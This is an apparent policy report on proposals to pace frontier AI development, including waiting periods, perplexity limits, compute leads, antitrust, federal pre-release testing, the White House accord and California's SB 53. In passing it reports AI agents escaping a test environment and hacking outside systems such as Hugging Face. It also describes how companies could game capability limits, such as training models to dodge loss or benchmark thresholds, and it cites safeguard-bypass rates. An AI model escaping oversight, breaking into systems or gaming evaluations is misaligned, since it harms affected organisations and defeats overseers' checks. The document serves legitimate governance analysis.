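On 30 November Amodei followed his essay with a sequel, in which he outlined US legislation based on five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing for the AI Futures Project, goes through them in detail:

- Risk assessment: a company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
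- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later frontier models until a waiting period had passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days.
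- Pacing the frontier: the government would hold back models that reached certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own.

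The waiting period is the most original of these proposals. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, without people understanding or intervening. He does not want to ban routine uses, such as writing code to filter data, which have long been common at AI companies. If a company takes four months to build each generation, a 90-day wait would mean that its researchers spend about three of those months working with the previous model instead of the new one. The cycle would continue, but people would have time to study each model before it helped build the next.

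Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The second delay is probably longer because the waits add up over successive models. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. Amodei's version covers only "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some of the waiting by improving its models in small steps.

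Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for legislation. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that such a wait would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if companies kept to it throughout the coming acceleration.

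Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

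### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring speed

Also on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

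OpenAI argues that careful companies will fall behind without shared rules. It says its own pause in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal is closer to an invitation to negotiate than a commitment.

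It does suggest a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2. If it gives a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss:

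loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token and n is the number of tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in prediction underlies most progress in AI. He published the prediction losses of OpenAI's own models despite some worry about informing competitors. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data, or a perplexity of about 2. He proposes that developers commit not to pass a given loss level until people have reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

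He thinks this is urgent because his data show pretraining loss falling faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. At the new rate, six weeks bring as much progress on this measure as almost ten months did before. However, the test data come from OpenAI's own code, so they may not show how fast models are improving at other tasks.

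In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but found three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his reasons in detail.

His main point is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capabilities at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

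Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

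Even honest scores are hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. As an invented example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln p adding up to 12 for each. If one model divides the passage into 12 tokens, its loss per token is 1. If the other uses 16, its loss per token is 0.75, and it looks closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem.

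In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how a company could cheat such a limit. It could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, and the model's perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this, but might miss a subtler trick. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because companies could improve a real standard over time.

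Besides the loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would be harder to cheat, but it would give companies more to argue about. OpenAI's single number is attractive partly because it leaves less room for judgement.

### What six weeks cost

Estimates of the American lead range from about three to eight months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models at the start of December. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).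 Sebastian Mallaby estimated in June that Chinese developers generally were about eight months behind.

| Estimate of the lead | Length | Share used by a six-week halt |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, benchmark scores | 3 months | 46% |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 20–23% |
| Mallaby, Chinese developers generally | 8 months | 17% |
| A more optimistic assumption | 12 months | 12% |

Raschka and Epoch AI compare open models with closed ones, so their figures only roughly measure the gap between China and the United States. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model about six months behind, further back than the best Chinese one. Both sets of figures also cover only models that outsiders can test, and either country could have a much better one in private.

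If the lead is 6 to 12 months, a six-week delay is about 12% to 23% of it, and Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". Lifland instead estimates how much the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. His median is only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

The percentages show what would happen if all American progress stopped for six weeks while China's continued, but Anthropic stopped only one training run. Its researchers can still develop methods, run experiments and improve existing models through reinforcement learning. They can apply what they discover to the delayed run, so the resulting model may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained six weeks earlier. Lifland estimates that such work makes up for all but two or three of the 42 days.

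Amodei was also comparing Anthropic with other American companies, which he says are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic delayed by six weeks, it could lose customers while the national lead stayed the same, because that lead depends on whichever American developer is ahead. If OpenAI continued at full speed, a delay by Anthropic might not help China.

By the same reasoning, the delay gives the rest of the world very little extra time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic wanted to protect its weights and improve the alignment of a particular model, and six weeks could be enough for useful work on both.

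### Whether a compute advantage makes pacing affordable

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, Avi Parrack argues that people worry too much about these few months. He thinks the real American advantage is computing power for AI, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. He uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping its compute, without restricting how widely people use AI.

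More compute allows a laboratory to run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but the benefit is less than proportional because some work has to happen in sequence. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. If speed is proportional to compute raised to some power a, then

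3.5ᵃ = 1.9, so a = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

The exponent is close to one half, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory could then give up a lot of its research compute before its lead began to shrink:

| Research compute, relative to the Chinese laboratory | Share of the American laboratory's compute | Relative research speed | Change in the lead over six months |
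|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 | +5.4 months |
| 2 times | 57% | 1.4 | +2.6 months |
| Equal | 29% | 1.0 | None |
| Half | 14% | 0.7 | −1.8 months |

If the American laboratory used twice as much research compute as the Chinese one, it would still extend its lead and have 43% of its compute left for safety, security or customers. The exponent also means that a cap must be strict to have much effect. Halving a laboratory's research compute slows it by only about 30%, and its compute must be cut by about three quarters to halve its speed.

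The calculation suggests that if dangerous capabilities are a year away at full American speed, slowing American research to the Chinese speed would delay them by nearly 11 months without changing the lead. That is close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wants. To gain much more time, the United States would have to use up its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

There is good reason to doubt the 1.9 figure, however, because a laboratory that much faster would add almost 11 months to its lead every year, and nothing in the measurements suggests this has happened. On the benchmarks Abiri cites, China narrowed the gap while the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity. Chinese developers may be making up the difference by copying or by using their chips more efficiently. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research. This is plausible,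 but his argument then relies on a change that has not yet shown up in the size of the lead.

He also suggests that pacing may not slow the United States down overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. If hurrying causes two months of interruptions a year, a company that avoids them can work about 17% more slowly and still make the same progress over the year. But this requires pacing to prevent the interruptions, and some might happen anyway.

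Parrack points out that even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them. Suppose China had one unit of compute and the United States had nine. If China used half its compute for research and American laboratories together used the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. That is a large economic advantage, but it is less reassuring in cybersecurity, where one attacker may need only a single weakness that all the defenders have missed.

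Parrack considers three objections to his own argument, and his figures give some idea of how serious each one is.

**A single American company could have more compute than China, even if China pooled all of its own while American companies competed separately.** If the United States had nine times as much AI compute as China, any company with more than a ninth of the American total would have more than all of China. A company with a fifth would have 1.8 times as much, enough to do research about 1.35 times as fast. To pool its compute, China would also have to stop using its chips for everything else.

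**Export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down.** If China's compute tripled, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only about 8% faster. The laboratory would need 86% of its compute to keep up. This objection is much more damaging, because the laboratory would have almost no room to slow down.

**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** American officials cannot see what Chinese laboratories are doing in private, so they could misjudge the gap. If the United States discovered that it was three months behind and returned to full speed, at 1.9 times China's pace, it would catch up in a little over three months. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both countries have equally capable AI, and if China were ahead, it would also have better AI for research. If recursive self-improvement,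 the danger that makes pacing attractive, were fast enough, the United States might never catch up.

### Stolen models

Parrack calls America's lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing model weights, copying secret methods or distilling American models (training a new model on their answers). He notes that frontier laboratories are not on course to stop another state from doing so.

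Slowing development gives companies time to improve their security, which could be worth more than the lead they give up. Suppose an eight-month lead has a 50% chance of being lost to theft, giving an expected lead of four months. If spending a month and a half on security shortens the lead to six and a half months but cuts the chance of theft to 30%, the expected lead rises to about 4.6 months. By this measure, the security work is worthwhile if it brings the chance of theft below about 38%.

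How a company slows down affects what a thief could steal. Under Amodei's waiting period, a finished model would sit on the company's servers for up to 90 days before it could help with research, but a thief could use it immediately. If a company delays pretraining instead, as Anthropic did, the new model's weights don't exist yet and can't be stolen, although the company's research methods remain a target.

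Larsen and colleagues describe a similar problem with limits on perplexity. If companies keep finding better training methods that they are not allowed to use, these discoveries build up. A spy could pass them to another country, or a company could break the limit and use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues suggest restricting research on pretraining methods as well, but admit that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves some unused capacity.

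### Objections to pacing

The most familiar objection to slowing frontier development is that it helps China. Amodei made a version of this argument to the Senate in 2023. He now replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees. This reply is strongest for short delays and for rules that slow public releases but not research. It becomes weaker as a slowdown gets longer, and it does little to answer people who believe that the first country to automate AI research will win permanently.

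The same answer makes the plan less attractive to China. Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips, and Parrack's version is designed to keep the United States ahead. A Chinese developer could reasonably suspect American companies of using safety to protect their dominance. Even if that suspicion is wrong, the plan gives China little reason to join, so Amodei's third step would probably require other concessions.

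Some critics in the United States distrust the companies for similar reasons and don't want them to decide the pace. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Altman and Brockman partly agree that the companies shouldn't decide alone, writing that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Lifland expects disputes over which models the government should block, because the science of risk assessment is undeveloped, but he prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He favours capping the compute for AI research over making progress conditional on safety assessments. A cap would require fewer disputed judgements about risk.

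Others think pacing doesn't go nearly far enough. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a company racing ahead to encourage others to adopt them.

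Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and hopes an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks development must be slowed for many years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead. If Lifland is right, no arrangement among American companies can provide enough time, and China's cooperation is essential. If Amodei is right, a domestic slowdown could provide much of the time needed, though even one year is longer than most of the table's estimates of the lead and would require either the compute advantage that Parrack describes or some restraint by China.

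### Why companies cannot simply agree on a speed

American companies that agree to slow AI development together risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release better products more slowly can look like an agreement to restrict supply. A company is generally free to slow down on its own.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of their customers' subscriptions. The commentator Amee Vanderpool reports that the suit relies heavily on events on the day of the essay, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded publicly to Amodei's proposal. The suit also cites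 the July staff letter, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements like these. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would require a waiver from competition law, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives publicly praising the same idea may not amount to one.

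Good intentions might not be enough to defend an agreement between AI companies under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule against competitive bidding, which the engineers defended by saying that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would have to show that their agreement did something more specific than protect them from competition, such as setting a narrow technical standard for testing.

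Lawyers disagree about how far antitrust law lets AI companies coordinate on safety. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can do more joint safety work under existing law than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing principles can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether slowing down together needs special protection. Sharing test methods or reports of dangerous incidents is probably easier to defend than agreeing on a timetable for new models, which would affect competition much more directly.

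Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the Trump administration suspects that the companies want to keep competitors out. The worry is reasonable, since an exemption could let the largest companies save money on research, delay improvements and agree on standards that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. A narrower exemption, covering only specified safety measures under a regulator's supervision, would reduce that danger.

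Competition law causes the most difficulty in an assurance game, where exchanging commitments would help most because companies need confidence in each other's restraint. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories could adopt "individually", which avoids an explicit deal but leaves each laboratory unsure what the others will do. Legislation would remove the problem, because companies subject to the same legal limit on the pace of development would not need to agree on one.

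## Government testing before release and voluntary accords in the United States

Congress has not set a legal limit on how fast American companies may develop AI. Since June 2026, however, the federal government has offered a voluntary scheme in which developers let officials test their most capable models shortly before release. The move was unexpected from President Trump, who had abolished a mandatory reporting scheme on his first day back in office and whose AI policy is mostly about national competitiveness.

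### What survived the change of policy

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. In another order three days later, he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to look for any of Biden's measures that hindered that goal. He left in place the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body that the Commerce Department had set up under Biden. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

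In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed this body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" from its name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long. But CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and continued testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also took on two tasks more closely tied to competition, examining rival countries' AI and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. Later that year it reported that the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Such results are useful to security officials and also help American developers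 promote their models.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full title begins with "Winning the Race", followed in July. The three orders that came with it, described in Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), sped up data centre construction, promoted exports of American AI, and required federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first. The plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to AI risks, and proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But it also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and supported research on interpreting and controlling AI systems.

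Much of the federal testing for catastrophic misuse therefore survived, but the government gave up compulsion and most of its interest in fairness and other social harms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from safety towards security, two problems that need separate work.

CAISI made further agreements with developers in May 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that major developers voluntarily let CAISI evaluate models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing results and did not cover every frontier company.

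### Why the order came in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks. By 2 June it had added another 150 organisations, Fortune (2026) reported.

Most people would call this responsible, but it let a private company decide who could repair their systems first. Officials also had no assurance that the next developer with such a model would hold it back. These are probably the main reasons an administration that disliked AI regulation began to want early access and some influence over who else got it.

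Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, according to PBS, adding that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way. Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

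The government then shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow releases.

If a review delayed each release by its full length, a 90-day review would use up all of a three-month lead in available models, or more than a third of an eight-month lead. A 30-day review would use up a third of the shorter lead and an eighth of the longer one. Either loss would occur only once if research continued, and the added delay might be very short because officials can test a model while the company finishes its own tests. Trump therefore had some reason to worry about the first version of the order, but much less to worry about the second.

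Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, called this "a full circle", since he had revoked Biden's order 17 months earlier. But Biden's order required companies to report on their own tests, while Trump's invites them to let officials do the testing and covers fewer dangers. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it said in a social media post that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

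### How the review works

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether it crosses the threshold.
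2. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials have to protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.
4. The developer decides when to release the model to everyone else.

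The 30 days in the order end with the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as ending with public release. Ordinary customers may therefore wait longer. If the partners have exclusive access for another 30 days, the public gets the model 60 days after the review begins.

That second month might improve security more than the tests do. A bank that uses the model to search its own software can repair the flaws it finds before criminals have a comparable tool. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can check reports of software flaws and decide which to fix first.

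Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the public has no right to see the results and developers may not see them in full. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or clearance. If officials find something alarming on the 29th day, the order lets them warn the developer but not stop the release.

The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about models in government systems could also attract thieves. The order came with no new money, although the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

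A voluntary testing scheme loses the most benefit when the developers that refuse to take part are the ones most likely to release a dangerous model. Suppose five developers each release a model with a 5% chance of a dangerous flaw, and a review catches 60% of such flaws in time for the developer to fix them. If all five take part, the expected number of dangerous releases falls from 0.25 to 0.10. If one refuses, it falls to 0.13, and the scheme keeps 80% of its benefit. But if the developer that refuses is careless and its model has a 15% chance of a dangerous flaw, the expected number falls from 0.35 to 0.23, compared with 0.14 under full participation. The scheme then keeps only 57% of its benefit.

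The benchmarks also measure only cyber capabilities. CAISI's agreements add biological and chemical risks, but neither focuses on models that act against their developers' wishes. That problem became obvious in July, when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a separate power, export control law, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

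In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had not explained its concern in detail in its letter, but that the company understood officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

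Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but outsiders could check its point about other models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce. According to GovConWire, a news site for government contractors, Anthropic made four commitments to work more closely with the government, including one on access to models before release.

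This episode probably made the voluntary review harder to refuse. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. If joining the review delays a model by five days, and a developer cares only about lost days of sales, joining is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a similar suspension by more than 26 percentage points. A smaller reduction is enough if taking a model away from existing customers does more damage than making new ones wait. But the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so developers have reason to doubt that a review would protect them.

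Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Such a process seems better for both companies and the public. Trump ruled out licensing because it would burden developers, but the possibility of a sudden ban under export law also burdens them, and they can't plan for it.

Other developers cooperated with the government that summer. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google also let officials see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

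### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the official it spoke to gave no details about the contents. On 4 August Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review it. The White House had no plans to publish it.

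The administration did not publicly explain the secrecy. Forlini suggests that it might have had national security reasons or might not have wanted outside experts' opinions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

There is a good case for keeping part of the framework secret. A developer that knew the benchmark questions could train a model to score below the threshold, and a detailed list of what officials test for might help attackers. Neither risk justifies hiding the timetable, the general standard or the conditions for becoming a trusted partner.

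On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had unusually broad support, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements and operating details, partly because the government could use its early access to deny or restrict public access to a model, and partly because Congress was considering laws on the same subject. They also argued that public discussion would help the country keep its lead over China, which Trump had wanted to protect by refusing to sign the first order.

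The letter made a separate complaint on behalf of smaller and open-source laboratories. If only the largest companies know the rules, they can prepare for them and perhaps influence them, which could strengthen their hold on the market. Semafor reported that companies that officials had not briefed might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Some smaller companies did, however, attend the August meeting. Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose from uncertainty, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

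The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem: the NSA's director has authority both to set the threshold and to decide whether a model crosses it. Nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may have its own reasons to value a model that is good at hacking. The Federation proposes that research centres that work for the government and take no money from developers should check the assessments, and that the government should publish criteria for trusted partners. Outside checks would take time, but agencies could do much of the work on the benchmarks before a model arrived.

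### The White House accord

By September several companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump gathered industry leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name used the term he had just ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

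Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- Internal controls: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
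- An internal check: a team inside the company confirms that the controls and monitoring work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An outside audit: an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- Board oversight: an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they report.

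These layers address some real failures. The internal team could have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them.

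The value of the outside audit depends on how independent it is, so it matters a great deal who chooses the auditor and how much access it has. Suppose a company's controls miss one dangerous fault in five, and the internal team and the auditor each miss half of the faults that reach them. One fault in 20 gets past all three if the auditor does its own investigation, but one in ten gets through if it only reads the internal team's reports, because it then finds nothing new.

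Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, and neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions a penalty, a deadline or a requirement to publish the audits. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign the accord.

The accord has no penalties like those in Han and colleagues' model, so it depends on each company believing that the others will comply. Six rivals signing the same text together is a reasonable start. But thorough monitoring can be expensive, and a company could save money by doing it badly while still formally having all four layers.

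The participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu writes that Sacks treated the matter as settled. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg did too, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), so this view is not limited to the company that most wants to slow down.

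The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. The signatories have shown little public sign of joint work since then. METR's October assessment of Anthropic is the kind of outside evaluation the accord describes, but Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators more than two weeks before it signed.

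### The contest over state laws

If governments turn such promises into law, Congress and the states may disagree about who should do it. Under pre-emption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The most important state law on frontier models is California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it exactly a year before the White House accord, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role any outside evaluators played in them. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days,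 or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The table compares it with the federal arrangements:

| | Who takes part | What they examine | Who sees the results | If a company doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign one | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | CAISI and the developer | No penalty for declining to sign |
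| June 2026 order | Developers that volunteer | Cyber capabilities | Officials, who may share them with developers and researchers | No power to block a release, though export law remains available |
| White House accord | Six companies | Each company's own safety controls | The company, its auditor and its board | A moral obligation only |
| SB 53 | Every developer above the computing threshold | Catastrophic risks, as the company assesses them | The public, with incident reports going to the state | Up to $1 million for each violation |

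SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's voluntary framework. As a result, a company that makes demanding promises is easier to penalise than one that makes weak ones. A company that lowers its safeguards under a competitor clause in its published framework can also argue that it has followed that framework. The laboratory in the earlier example would lose $100 million by waiting four weeks, so a $1 million fine under SB 53 would do little to change its decision, though bad publicity might.

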